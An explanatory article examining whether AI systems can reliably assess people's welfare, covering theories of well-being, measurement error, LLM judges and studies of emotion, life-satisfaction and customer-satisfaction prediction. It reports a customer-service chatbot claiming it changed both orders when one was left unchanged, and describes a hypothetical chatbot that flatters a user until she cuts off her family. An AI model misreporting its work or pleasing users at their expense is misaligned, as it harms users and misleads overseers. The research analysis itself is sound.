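# Can AI systems reliably assess the welfare of those they serve?

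## What is an AI assessment of welfare?

An AI assessment of welfare is any statement or score that an AI system gives about a person's or animal's feelings, interests or quality of life. Welfare, or well-being, means how well a being's life is going for that being. Language models rate the moods of the people who write to them, judge whether a conversation helped, estimate how satisfied someone is with life and predict what a patient who cannot speak would want. Other systems score pain in farm animals. How much to rely on these assessments depends on their accuracy and on how the system was trained, since developers often train chatbots to give answers that people like.

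In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published an assessment of this sort, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*. Its researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations and kept the 131,484 in which people sought things like advice, coaching, counselling or company. They used an automated tool that shows overall patterns while keeping individual conversations private. To measure changes in tone, they left out roleplay and short exchanges and had a small Claude model rate each user's first three and last three messages from "very negative" to "very positive". They then turned the ratings into numbers between −1 and +1. On average, users' last messages were rated slightly more positive than their first.

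Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had analysed expressed language in single conversations, not emotional states, and they did not claim that talking to Claude leaves people feeling better. In a footnote, they offered another explanation for the shift in tone, that people may set out a problem in their early messages, which sounds negative, and then discuss it in more neutral words. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reproduces the model's instructions, which were to ignore the subject matter and rate only the tone. In one example, the correct rating for "I feel such peace thinking about death" is positive. That is defensible as a rating of tone, but it would be a very poor rating of how the writer is doing.

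### Four things a report can be about

"Doing well" can mean several things. Suppose a user named Dana has quarrelled with her sister and describes the quarrel to a chatbot every evening. The chatbot agrees with her, and its answers encourage her to see her sister, and later two of her friends, as a drain on her. Dana enjoys the conversations, feels understood, and stops seeing all three people.

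Dana feels good at nine in the evening, and a report might concern that momentary feeling. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this "affect" in its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being*. It recommends asking about a period of 24 hours or less because people misremember how they felt over longer periods. A report might instead concern satisfaction, meaning her approval of a service or an answer, which she expresses by pressing the thumbs-up button. People can approve of an answer that harms them and dislike one that helps, so her approval is evidence of how she sees the answer and only indirect evidence about her life.

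Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgement of her life as a whole, which surveys usually collect on a scale from 0 to 10. Dana might answer seven. Dana's interests are what would be good for her, whether or not she feels or believes it. It may be in her interest to still be on speaking terms with her sister in ten years, even if none of the other three reflects that. Someone who reads "the user is doing well" in a model's output cannot tell which of the four it refers to.

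Dana is the obvious person to ask about her feelings, satisfaction and life satisfaction, and her answer is a self-report. A statement about her state from anyone or anything else is a proxy report, so every AI assessment is a proxy report. The OECD holds that one member of a household should not answer questions about another's subjective well-being at all. Statistical offices can follow that rule because they can usually ask the person directly.

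Others turn to models because asking people is slow, expensive or impossible. For *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations, far more than people could read, to measure how often Claude undermined people's own judgement. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used an LLM judge, a large language model that scores conversations or answers, to assess whether chatbots supported human flourishing in 48,540 simulated conversations. A majority of the expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists scale and low cost among the usual arguments for LLM judges, but argues that adoption has run ahead of the evidence that they work.

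Questionnaires also have gaps. Anthropic surveyed its users for *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). *Anthropic: cómo se usa la IA importa más que cuánto* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that 2,192 people answered in March but only 28% completed the follow-up six months later, and those who had cut down on Claude dropped out more often. If some of them cut down because Claude was doing them no good, the survey lost the most important answers. Infants, unconscious patients, many people with advanced dementia, and animals cannot fill in a questionnaire.

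### Three theories of welfare

Interests are the hardest of the four to assess because people disagree about what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, each experience counts according to how intense it is and how long it lasts. A hedonist would add up the pleasure of Dana's evenings, subtract whatever loneliness follows, and do the same for the rest of her life. If the loneliness never comes, then on this view cutting off her sister did Dana no harm. So even a hedonist needs far more evidence than the tone of one conversation to assess her welfare.

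The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked while she believed they were real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more from life than feeling good. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is itself useful, because people get more pleasure from reading, games or friends when they care about those things for their own sake. The encyclopedia argues that philosophers often dismiss hedonism too quickly because of the machine.

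On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists adopted this idea partly because choices can reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. How well Dana is doing then depends on which desires count. Tonight she wants to talk to the chatbot and be left alone by her family, and she gets both, so she is doing well on a theory of present desires. But if she most wants, for her life as a whole, to stay close to her sister, she is doing badly on a theory that gives priority to such global desires. An informed-desire theorist would ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including that the chatbot had heard only one side of the quarrel.

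Measuring welfare by simply counting satisfied desires has the odd consequence that addiction can improve an addict's life. Derek Parfit illustrated this with an imaginary drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning. The supply is free and never runs out, and each dose satisfies a strong desire. A chatbot that created a nightly craving for itself and then satisfied it would also score well on this measure.

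Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Dana has lost a good deal according to most such lists, and her contentment does not make up for it. Critics call this view elitist, and the complaint has some force when a company applies its own list to its customers. A hybrid view weakens this objection by holding that things like friendship improve a person's life only if the person also enjoys or wants them.

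These theories often agree. Someone in constant pain, who wants it to stop and can no longer see her friends, is badly off according to all of them. But in a case like Dana's, two assessors with different theories could have every message she ever wrote, make no factual mistakes, and still give her opposite scores. A welfare score therefore depends on a theory of welfare, even if its makers have not named one.

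### How a score can go wrong

A score is valid if it captures what its makers have decided it should capture, and repeatable if it gives the same result when someone assesses the same case again. A model that follows Anthropic's tone instructions exactly will rate the sentence about death as positive every time, so its ratings are perfectly repeatable but invalid as a measure of welfare. Anthropic tested how well the model recognises tone by comparing its ratings with the labels on standard collections of text. The model matched 92.4% of the labels on film reviews and 67.6% on tweets, where the best system Anthropic cited reached 73.4%. The company's published checks did not include asking Claude users how they felt.

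LLM judges in general show the same split. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges with some edits that left the assessed quality unchanged and other small edits that altered it. Judges that met a high threshold for consistency scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the edit didn't matter, but 0.319 for changing it when the edit did. Published repeatability figures can also mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a case in which a judge gets 0.52 on a standard statistic. A scorer that made no errors would also get 0.52, because the number depends largely on which answers the researchers chose for scoring.

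Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches actual outcomes. If a system gives each of 100 users an 80% chance of being lonely, about 80 of them should turn out to be lonely. Good calibration alone doesn't make an assessment useful. If one user in ten is lonely (the base rate), a system that gives every user a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who is lonely. Checking calibration requires ground truth, which here is independent evidence of who is lonely, and getting it usually means asking people.

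A simple model ties validity and repeatability together:

report = true welfare + systematic error + random error

Systematic error recurs in the same direction whenever the system assesses similar cases. For example, a model that treats politeness as a sign of contentment will overrate the welfare of polite people. Random error varies between assessments with the wording of the question or the choice of messages. Following measurement theory in the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues link systematic error to validity and random error to repeatability, which they call reliability.

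Suppose Dana's true welfare is 5 out of 10, a model overrates people like her by 1 point, and single reports vary with a standard deviation of 2, so one might be 4 and the next 8. If the random errors are independent, the average of *n* reports has a standard deviation of 2/√*n*, which is 0.2 for 100 reports and 0.02 for 10,000. But the average approaches 6. With 10,000 reports, the usual 95% interval runs from about 5.96 to 6.04, which excludes the true value. In general, if *b* is the systematic error and σ is the standard deviation of the random error, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*, and more reports shrink only the second term. Similarly, a study of 131,484 conversations can measure the average change in tone very precisely without showing whether tone is a good guide to welfare.

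Adding different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge meant to catch false statements by AI agents. The judge also counted cases where an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring method, because the fault lay in the question they were given.

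Comparisons between ratings can be more reliable than the ratings themselves. If a model overrates everyone by 1 point at all times, the difference between before and after is still correct. The comparison is wrong when the error differs between the two ratings, and Anthropic's footnote describes how that could happen. If people's opening messages sound worse than they feel, because that is where they explain the problem, their tone will improve during the conversation even if their mood doesn't change.

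### Why training matters

The way developers train assistants is a likely source of systematic error. They first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Human raters then compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people would choose. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

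Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, accept that training on human approval works well when people can judge an answer on the spot, such as by seeing whether code runs. They argue that in relationships and hard personal decisions, what people want to hear often differs from what serves them best. Some training uses rewards other than human approval. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic described a training step in which one instance of Claude graded another's relationship advice against the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

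The central worry is that a system rewarded for users' approval is biased when it judges their welfare. A financial adviser whose bonus depends on client ratings has a motive to overstate how well the clients' savings are doing. A model could show a similar bias without any motive. If training has rewarded answers that please users, the model may also have learned to treat a pleased user as a good outcome, and it could apply that association when asked how a user is doing. Dana, who is pleased every evening, would then get a high score. The systematic error would be largest for people whom the chatbot pleases without helping, and averaging over more of them would not reveal it.

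## How well can AI tell how people feel and how their lives are going?

The most direct way to check an AI's assessment of someone is to compare it with that person's self-report, though people sometimes answer carelessly. Researchers have done this for feelings, life satisfaction and satisfaction with an AI's work. They can't do it in the same way for what is in a person's interests, because people can be wrong about that. On the evidence so far, language models judge strangers' feelings about as well as other people do, and sometimes better. But people aren't very good at this, and the models' errors about any one person are often large.

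### Naming the emotions in a text

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 729 posts that 123 social media users in the United States had written in the past year. The users labelled each of their own posts with every emotion they thought it expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same posts.

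The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an assessor's labels that the author also chose. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the assessor found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Dana labels a post "sadness", "anger" and "love", and a model answers "sadness" and "annoyance". One of the model's two labels is right, so its precision is 0.5. It found one of Dana's three labels, so its recall is 0.33. The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is 0.4, and a perfect match would score 1. Picking every emotion on the list doesn't help, because it lowers precision, and picking only the most obvious one keeps recall low.

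Li and colleagues averaged F1 scores across emotions. The models scored 0.40, the strangers who resembled the author 0.32 and the other strangers 0.28, all of which are low. The models scored higher because they had better recall, finding on average 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, while the two groups of strangers found 29% and 24%. The models' precision was 0.38, the same as that of the similar strangers, so typically more than half of their labels were emotions the author hadn't chosen. A company that used such labels to find unhappy users would miss many of them and wrongly flag many other people.

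Part of the shortfall comes from the test. It has 28 options, and an assessor who ticks "joy" where the author ticked "excitement" gets no credit. Authors also labelled what their posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them, and this may differ from what they felt at the time. Other misses are harder to blame on the test. One author introduced a pet dove briefly and plainly, then marked love, excitement and optimism, none of which was obvious from the text. Some posts came from Reddit discussions and made little sense without the rest of the thread. Some authors marked "neutral" on posts full of emotional language. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely improved their scores.

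Where everyone did well, the writer had usually named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you". In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) took 300 first-person accounts of emotional events, hid the emotion word wherever the writer had used one, and asked four models to supply it. The models matched the writer's own label only 12% to 18% of the time. This scoring is harsh, because the models could answer with any word and a near-synonym may have counted as wrong.

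Malik and colleagues also attached different ages, genders and cultures to the same accounts, and the models' answers shifted. All four models inferred weaker emotions when the prompt described the writer as coming from a Confucian culture. Cultures may differ in how strongly people feel about the same event, so the shift is not necessarily a mistake. If it is, the error is systematic and affects everyone in the group.

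Newer models do better, but not on all emotions. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in Britain and the United States, with the narrators' own labels, and had five strangers read each of 500 accounts. The researchers calculated F1 separately for each account. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, against 0.56 for the strangers. On positive emotions, the strangers scored 0.62, GPT-5.2 0.56 and Claude 0.49. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

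An assessor that detects fear but misses hope could make people seem worse off than they are. The F1 scores alone overstate this risk, because both models came closer than the strangers did to the narrators' own ratings of how strong their positive feelings were. The models and the strangers also did about equally well on positive emotions when the researchers pooled all the labels instead of scoring each story separately.

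Sun and colleagues found that models got worse at identifying a narrator's negative emotions when given their own explanations of what the event meant to the narrator. F1 for these emotions fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.06 for Claude. The explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which the researchers suspect skewed the final answers.

### Pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up

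Psychologists often place feelings on two scales instead of naming them. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how calm or worked up the person is. Anxiety and dejection are both unpleasant, but arousal is high in anxiety and low in dejection. A model that measures only valence can't tell them apart, although anxious and dejected people need different kinds of help.

Most software that detects emotion in speech learns from labels given by outside listeners, because those are easy to collect. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether such systems, and some general language models, could predict what speakers say about their own feelings. They mainly used 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient,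 which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also drops when one set is consistently higher than the other.

For valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), most systems' ratings agreed with the speakers' own at between 0.26 and 0.34. For arousal (how worked up someone is), no system scored above 0.13 and most were close to zero. One audio model's arousal ratings agreed with outside listeners' at 0.48 but with the speakers' own at only 0.03. It had learned how worked up people sound, which revealed almost nothing about how worked up they felt. Human listeners' averaged ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal, so the software did about as well as the people whose labels it had learned from.

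The researchers got a much better result for arousal, 0.53, on a collection of acted conversations. But the actors had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were judging themselves partly from the outside, as a listener would.

Models estimated valence far better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-20B, to score each passage's personal significance from 1 to 5. Agreement with the speakers' own valence ratings was near zero for the least significant monologues and reached 0.8 for the most significant. For the acted conversations, it rose from about 0.25 to 0.7. This is encouraging for chatbots, since people who confide in one mostly talk about things that matter to them. However, gpt-oss-20B produced both the significance scores and the best valence estimates, so it may have given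 higher significance scores to passages whose emotion it could easily judge. The researchers checked a tenth of the significance scores, and only for obvious errors.

AI can assess people's feelings more easily from their written answers about them. In a 2026 research competition, teams used such answers to predict how American service workers had rated their own feelings. The workers had answered the question "How are you feeling?" over several years, some with short essays and some with lists of words. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used GPT-5. Its estimates correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in valence ratings and 31% in arousal ratings.

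The strong arousal result came largely from workers whose earlier answers and ratings were in the prompt. Seeing how a person's words matched their ratings helped the model judge that person's feelings more accurately. The researchers had also noticed that models tended to pick emotions that were too strong, so they told the model to choose the weakest level the text supported.

They then tried to forecast how each worker's ratings would change next, and the text was little help. Forecasts from a simple formula that used only the worker's latest rating correlated with the actual changes at 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. A similar formula that also used the latest text did worse, at 0.43 and 0.41. The winning system did slightly better than either, also without using the text. One likely reason is that people who report an extreme mood tend to drift back towards their usual one, and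 a rating shows more clearly than an essay how extreme the mood was.

A field test with a more recent model gives similar figures. For *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 young adults use a supportive chat agent for two weeks while Claude Opus 4.8 estimated their feelings. The participants rated themselves on nine-point scales before and after each of 1,093 conversations and never saw the model's estimates. At the start of a conversation, the model's estimates of valence correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.68, with an average error of 1.2 points. A method based on a dictionary of emotional words reached 0.32. For arousal, the model's correlation was only 0.24. The system converted all speech to text before passing it to the model, so tone of voice was lost. One participant complained that the model took her emotions "way too extreme", and another pointed out that venting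 isn't the same as being angry.

The model also underestimated how much better people felt after the conversations, and it wrongly estimated that they had become calmer. On average, participants' own ratings rose by 0.53 points for valence (how good they felt) and 0.33 points for arousal. The average errors that Quan and colleagues published imply that the model's estimates rose by only 0.18 points for valence and fell by 0.63 points for arousal.

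Participants couldn't easily have noticed any of this. After each conversation they rated how well the agent had understood them, and the average was 5.45 out of 7. These ratings had little to do with how accurate the agent's estimates were, and depended more on whether it had asked good questions and acknowledged the feeling before offering advice. So when Dana says that her chatbot really understands her, she is mostly describing its manner, which tells us very little about whether it could report her mood correctly.

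Measures of tone and mood can also give different results when someone evaluates a service. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a pilot trial of a chatbot teaching mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. Its users' language became more positive than that of people who used an ordinary chatbot. But when both groups reported their mood by picking an emoji, the difference was not statistically significant. A pilot study with a coarse mood scale could easily miss a real effect, so the chatbot may still have helped. Even so, a developer who measured only tone, as Anthropic did in its study of emotional conversations, could report an advantage that users' own answers don't confirm.

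Such doubts have already influenced the law. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. For example, an employer may not use webcam software to score the mood of call-centre staff. In the Act's recitals, the legislators explained that they had serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so differently over time. They also pointed to the imbalance of power between employers and workers and the risk of discrimination.

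The ban doesn't cover tools that judge mood only from the words someone types, because the content of a text is not biometric data. It also doesn't cover the detection of physical states such as pain or tiredness. Treating text differently makes sense as a protection against surveillance, since people can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces. It is less convincing as a judgement about accuracy. Software that reads text is better at valence than software that reads voices, but the evidence above suggests it is often poor at arousal, and it may well struggle with cultural differences too.

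### Life satisfaction

A person can be in a bad mood and still be satisfied with life, so even a perfect reader of moods would not know how someone would answer a survey question about life satisfaction. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict that answer from a person's circumstances. They drew 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and wrote a short profile of each person, including details such as income, health, education, job, religion, country and how much freedom the person felt. They then asked four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) to estimate each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

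For comparison, the researchers used linear regression, a statistical method much older than AI. It gives each circumstance a weight, adds up the weighted values and picks the weights that best fit people whose answers are already known. The researchers fitted it on 80% of the sample and tested it on the rest. Its predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for the best language models and 1.80 for the worst. The gap between the regression and the worst model, 0.43 points, is about the size of the effect that researchers usually find for unemployment or marriage.

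The regression had an advantage because it was trained on the answers of about 51,000 people, which the language models didn't have access to. This suggests that anyone who already has good survey data should use the regression. The language models' errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet access, where survey data is often scarce and a language model is therefore more tempting to use.

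Errors were also largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, more so with the language models than with the regression. When an estimator has little information about someone, it is most accurate on average if it guesses close to the average. Such guesses are close for the many people who answer 6, 7 or 8, but too high for someone who answers 3. A government or company that used these estimates to find people who are struggling would therefore tend to miss them.

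The models also flattened differences between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, the researchers found that countries' average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe much less. In the models' estimates, nearly all of these differences shrank to within half a point, and in Llama's to within 0.2. The models rated people in the three Latin American countries no higher than their circumstances would suggest, and sometimes lower. They made little use of the person's country, although every profile stated it.

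Some of the errors came from how the models weighed people's circumstances. All four gave too little weight to income and sense of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. All except Claude predicted that more education would greatly increase life satisfaction, although it makes little difference after accounting for income and health. Income matters more to life satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models applied nearly the same income effect everywhere.

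Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how closely words are related. People often write about education as part of a good life, and a model might base a prediction on that association. To test this, they ran an experiment with invented facts that no model could have learned, and they registered its design and analysis in advance. In one version, fake research papers in the prompt reported that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers then added clauses to the profiles that ranged gradually from unicorn voices to a dinosaur companion, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The fake papers covered only the two ends of that range.

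The predictions of GPT-4o mini and Gemma changed gradually from one end of the path to the other, and Llama's did so less evenly. A model that applied the findings strictly would have changed its predictions only at the ends. When the researchers swapped which end was good for people, the trend reversed, and fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no trend. Claude was largely an exception, as its changes were too small to be statistically significant anywhere on the path.

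This is good evidence that most of the models generalise by similarity, but weaker evidence that they do so wrongly. A person who believed the papers might also guess that messages from mythical beings are good for you, since they are a lot like unicorn voices. And Claude's predictions barely moved even at the ends, where the papers applied directly, so it may have largely ignored them. The survey comparison is stronger evidence against the models, because their weights for education and income were measurably off.

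The researchers also tried to correct Claude's estimates by adding a sentence saying that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan African countries than in most other regions. Its estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved part of the way towards the survey results. Its estimates for Latin American countries also changed, although the added sentence didn't mention them. Anyone who corrects a model's estimates for one group in this way therefore has to check its estimates for other groups too.

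All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. They were also given a list of circumstances, while a chatbot usually has a person's own words. Two people with the same job, income and health can feel very differently about their lives, and only one of them may tell a chatbot about wanting to leave. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that people's own accounts contain much of the information missing from such a list, at least about mood.

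### Satisfaction with an AI's work

Predicting whether someone liked an answer seems easier, because an LLM judge can read the whole request and answer. Satisfied users aren't necessarily better off, but developers still want to predict satisfaction, and many use LLM judges to do it.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that reads a scientist's chosen papers, profiles the scientist's interests and writes reports to suit them. It did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges. The researchers then watched 21 computer scientists use it for 90 minutes each. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Among other complaints, they said that some profiles overstated what they knew and some suggestions were too narrow. The earlier tests had caught none of these problems.

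Next, the researchers checked whether LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. They gave four judges the same information the scientists had, along with six worked examples, and asked whether the scientist would like a given output. For every output that a scientist had disliked, the test included two that the same scientist had liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that.

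The test was hard because one of the two liked outputs in each set was the one that most resembled the disliked output in style. A judge can also have some useful information and still fail to beat a guess that is right 67% of the time. But a developer who relied on these judges to find dissatisfied users would have gained little over assuming everyone was happy. Using LLM judges is common. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalised AI from a leading language-technology conference in 2025 and found that 17 used LLM judges, while only two ran studies with real end users.

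A larger study suggests that the judges lack information about the individual user. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used 6,474 chatbot answers that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. Scores from judges given no information about the user correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. When the researchers gave a judge a summary of the user's earlier ratings and complaints, and adjusted its scores to the user's usual range, the correlation rose to 0.36.

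Most of that gain seems to come from knowing how the person rates things in general. A much simpler method, which reused the same user's rating of a similar earlier answer without judging the new one, reached a correlation of 0.33. The main tests used a small model, Qwen3-8B. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the correlation reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in users' ratings. Wang and colleagues also ranked chatbots by the satisfaction their Qwen-based judge predicted, but they recommend such rankings only as a first screening before asking real users.

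Asking a model narrower questions also helps it predict how satisfied people are. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used 223 conversations about Microsoft's cloud service, each rated from 1 to 4 by the person who had chatted with the assistant. Predicting the same average score for every conversation gave a typical error of 0.82 points. Asking GPT-3.5 directly how satisfied the user would be gave a larger error, 0.90. The researchers then added eight narrower questions, such as whether the answers were concise and whether they cited suitable sources, and trained a small neural network to predict each rater's score from all nine answers. The error fell to 0.42, compared with 0.78 when they trained the network on the direct question alone.

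The improvement may be less impressive than it looks. The researchers also tested their method on 741 ratings of synthetic conversations, where they report an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40 with the raters' scores. Those figures are inconsistent if both describe the whole set. A constant guess has an error of 0.82, so predictions with a correlation of 0.40 can't have an error below 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.75. The researchers may have calculated the correlation separately for each rater, in which case much of the drop in error would come from learning which raters are generous and which are strict. It fits this explanation that, on the real conversations, removing the rater-specific part of the network raised the error from 0.42 to 0.60, more than any other single change did.

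Hashemi and colleagues also found that the remaining difficulty was getting the model to answer the eight narrow questions as people did. When they gave the network the raters' own answers instead, its predictions of satisfaction on the real conversations correlated with the actual ratings at 0.72, so people's answers explained much of their satisfaction. But on whether a conversation was repetitive, concise or efficient, GPT-3.5's answers had almost no correlation with the raters'. That model is long out of date, and a current one might answer such questions much better.

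An AI judge can agree with human annotators without being right about how users feel. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations and said which assistant the user would find more satisfying. LLM judges agreed with them in 59% of ratings, while the annotators agreed with one another in only 47%. Because the annotators were guessing about someone else's satisfaction, these figures show only that the judges guess much as people do, not that they are better at it. The audio model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested also agreed with annotators about arousal, but it hardly agreed at all with the speakers' own reports.

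## Is a satisfied user better off?

Even a perfect measure of users' satisfaction would be only indirect evidence of how they are doing. For simple tasks, researchers have measured the gap between satisfaction and benefit by checking whether satisfied customers got what they asked for. In randomised trials, they have also followed people for several weeks and compared how much those people liked an AI with how much it helped them.

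### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often use a cheap test to choose between versions of a customer-service chatbot. An LLM plays the customers, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested whether good scores mean customers get what they came for.

The simulated customers wanted an imaginary shop or airline to do things like change an order or rebook a flight. The chatbot could look up and edit records in a database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with the state it should have been in. For the airline, this check used no AI. For the shop, a language model also judged part of the result, but its judgement changed the outcome in fewer than 5% of cases. The researchers therefore had a ground truth that hardly depended on anyone's opinion, which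 is rare in this field.

The main part of the study covered about 3,700 conversations with chatbots in 25 configurations, built on models from six companies. The human ratings covered 150 conversations from a smaller set, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in 12 configurations. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of those configurations, three by cutting replies short and one by stopping the chatbot after six steps. They asked three people to rate the feeling of being served in each conversation, from 1 to 7. The raters saw only what a customer would see, and didn't know the configuration or whether the task had succeeded. The researchers counted the customer as satisfied if the panel's rating was at least 5.

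| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel satisfied | 23 | 17 | 40 | 57.5% |
| Panel not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 110 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 150 | 57.3% |

Someone who picked one of these conversations at random, without seeing its rating, should have put the chance of failure at 57.3%. Learning that the panel was satisfied would have changed this to 57.5%, which is no change worth mentioning. Bayes' rule shows why:

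odds of failure, given satisfaction = odds of failure × P(satisfied | failed) / P(satisfied | succeeded)

The panel was satisfied with 23 of the 86 failures and 17 of the 64 successes, or 27% of each. The fraction on the right is therefore almost exactly 1, so the odds barely change.

Averaging thousands of ratings can't show a company which chatbot did better when the ratings are unrelated to success. It could if the ratings were even a weak signal of success. For example, if 50% of the satisfied conversations had failed, each rating would provide a little information about success.

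With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from roughly 42% to 73%, so these counts alone can't rule out a modest link. The full set of 150 ratings is better evidence. Their correlation with success was −0.147, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.01, so any positive link is probably very small. The panel also rated how respectful, clear and helpful the chatbot seemed and whether they would come back, and none of these ratings predicted success any better. Of the conversations that seemed helpful, 63% had failed.

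In one conversation, a customer asked the shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size small. The chatbot checked who he was, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. The panel rated the conversation 5.5, but the chatbot had left one of the orders unchanged. The configuration that stopped after six steps never completed a task, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12, because every message up to that point sounded helpful. The panel did give low ratings to the three configurations with shortened replies, where customers could see that something was wrong, but its high ratings for failures that read smoothly cancelled out the information in those low ratings.

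Scores from two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the panel's satisfaction ratings at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the raters agreed with one another. A company that checked its judge against human ratings, as is common, would have found it excellent, but still could not have told from the scores how many customers had got what they wanted.

The panel members were not customers, however, and the researchers had told them to rate the experience rather than the outcome. A real customer would notice when a T-shirt arrived in the wrong colour, and might then give a much lower rating. The finding applies to satisfaction at the end of a conversation, which is when chatbots usually ask for a rating.

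### What the judge can see

Bodhwani and colleagues also had LLM judges play two roles when scoring the conversations from the 25 configurations. As an ordinary shopper, the judge saw only the chat and rated how it felt. As a supervisor, the judge also saw the customer's goal and everything the chatbot had done in the database, and scored whether the chatbot had followed the rules and solved the problem.

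Overall, 40.2% of these conversations failed, compared with 32.7% of those that satisfied the shopper and 20.0% of those that the supervisor accepted. The researchers also calculated that the supervisor would score a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 73% of the time. The shopper would do so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The chatbot said in the chat that it had changed the orders, but only the database showed whether it had. Even a more capable judge often couldn't have found out from the chat alone. The researchers conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not its capability. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two roles were also asked different questions. The supervisor was told to look for a solved problem, which may explain part of its advantage.

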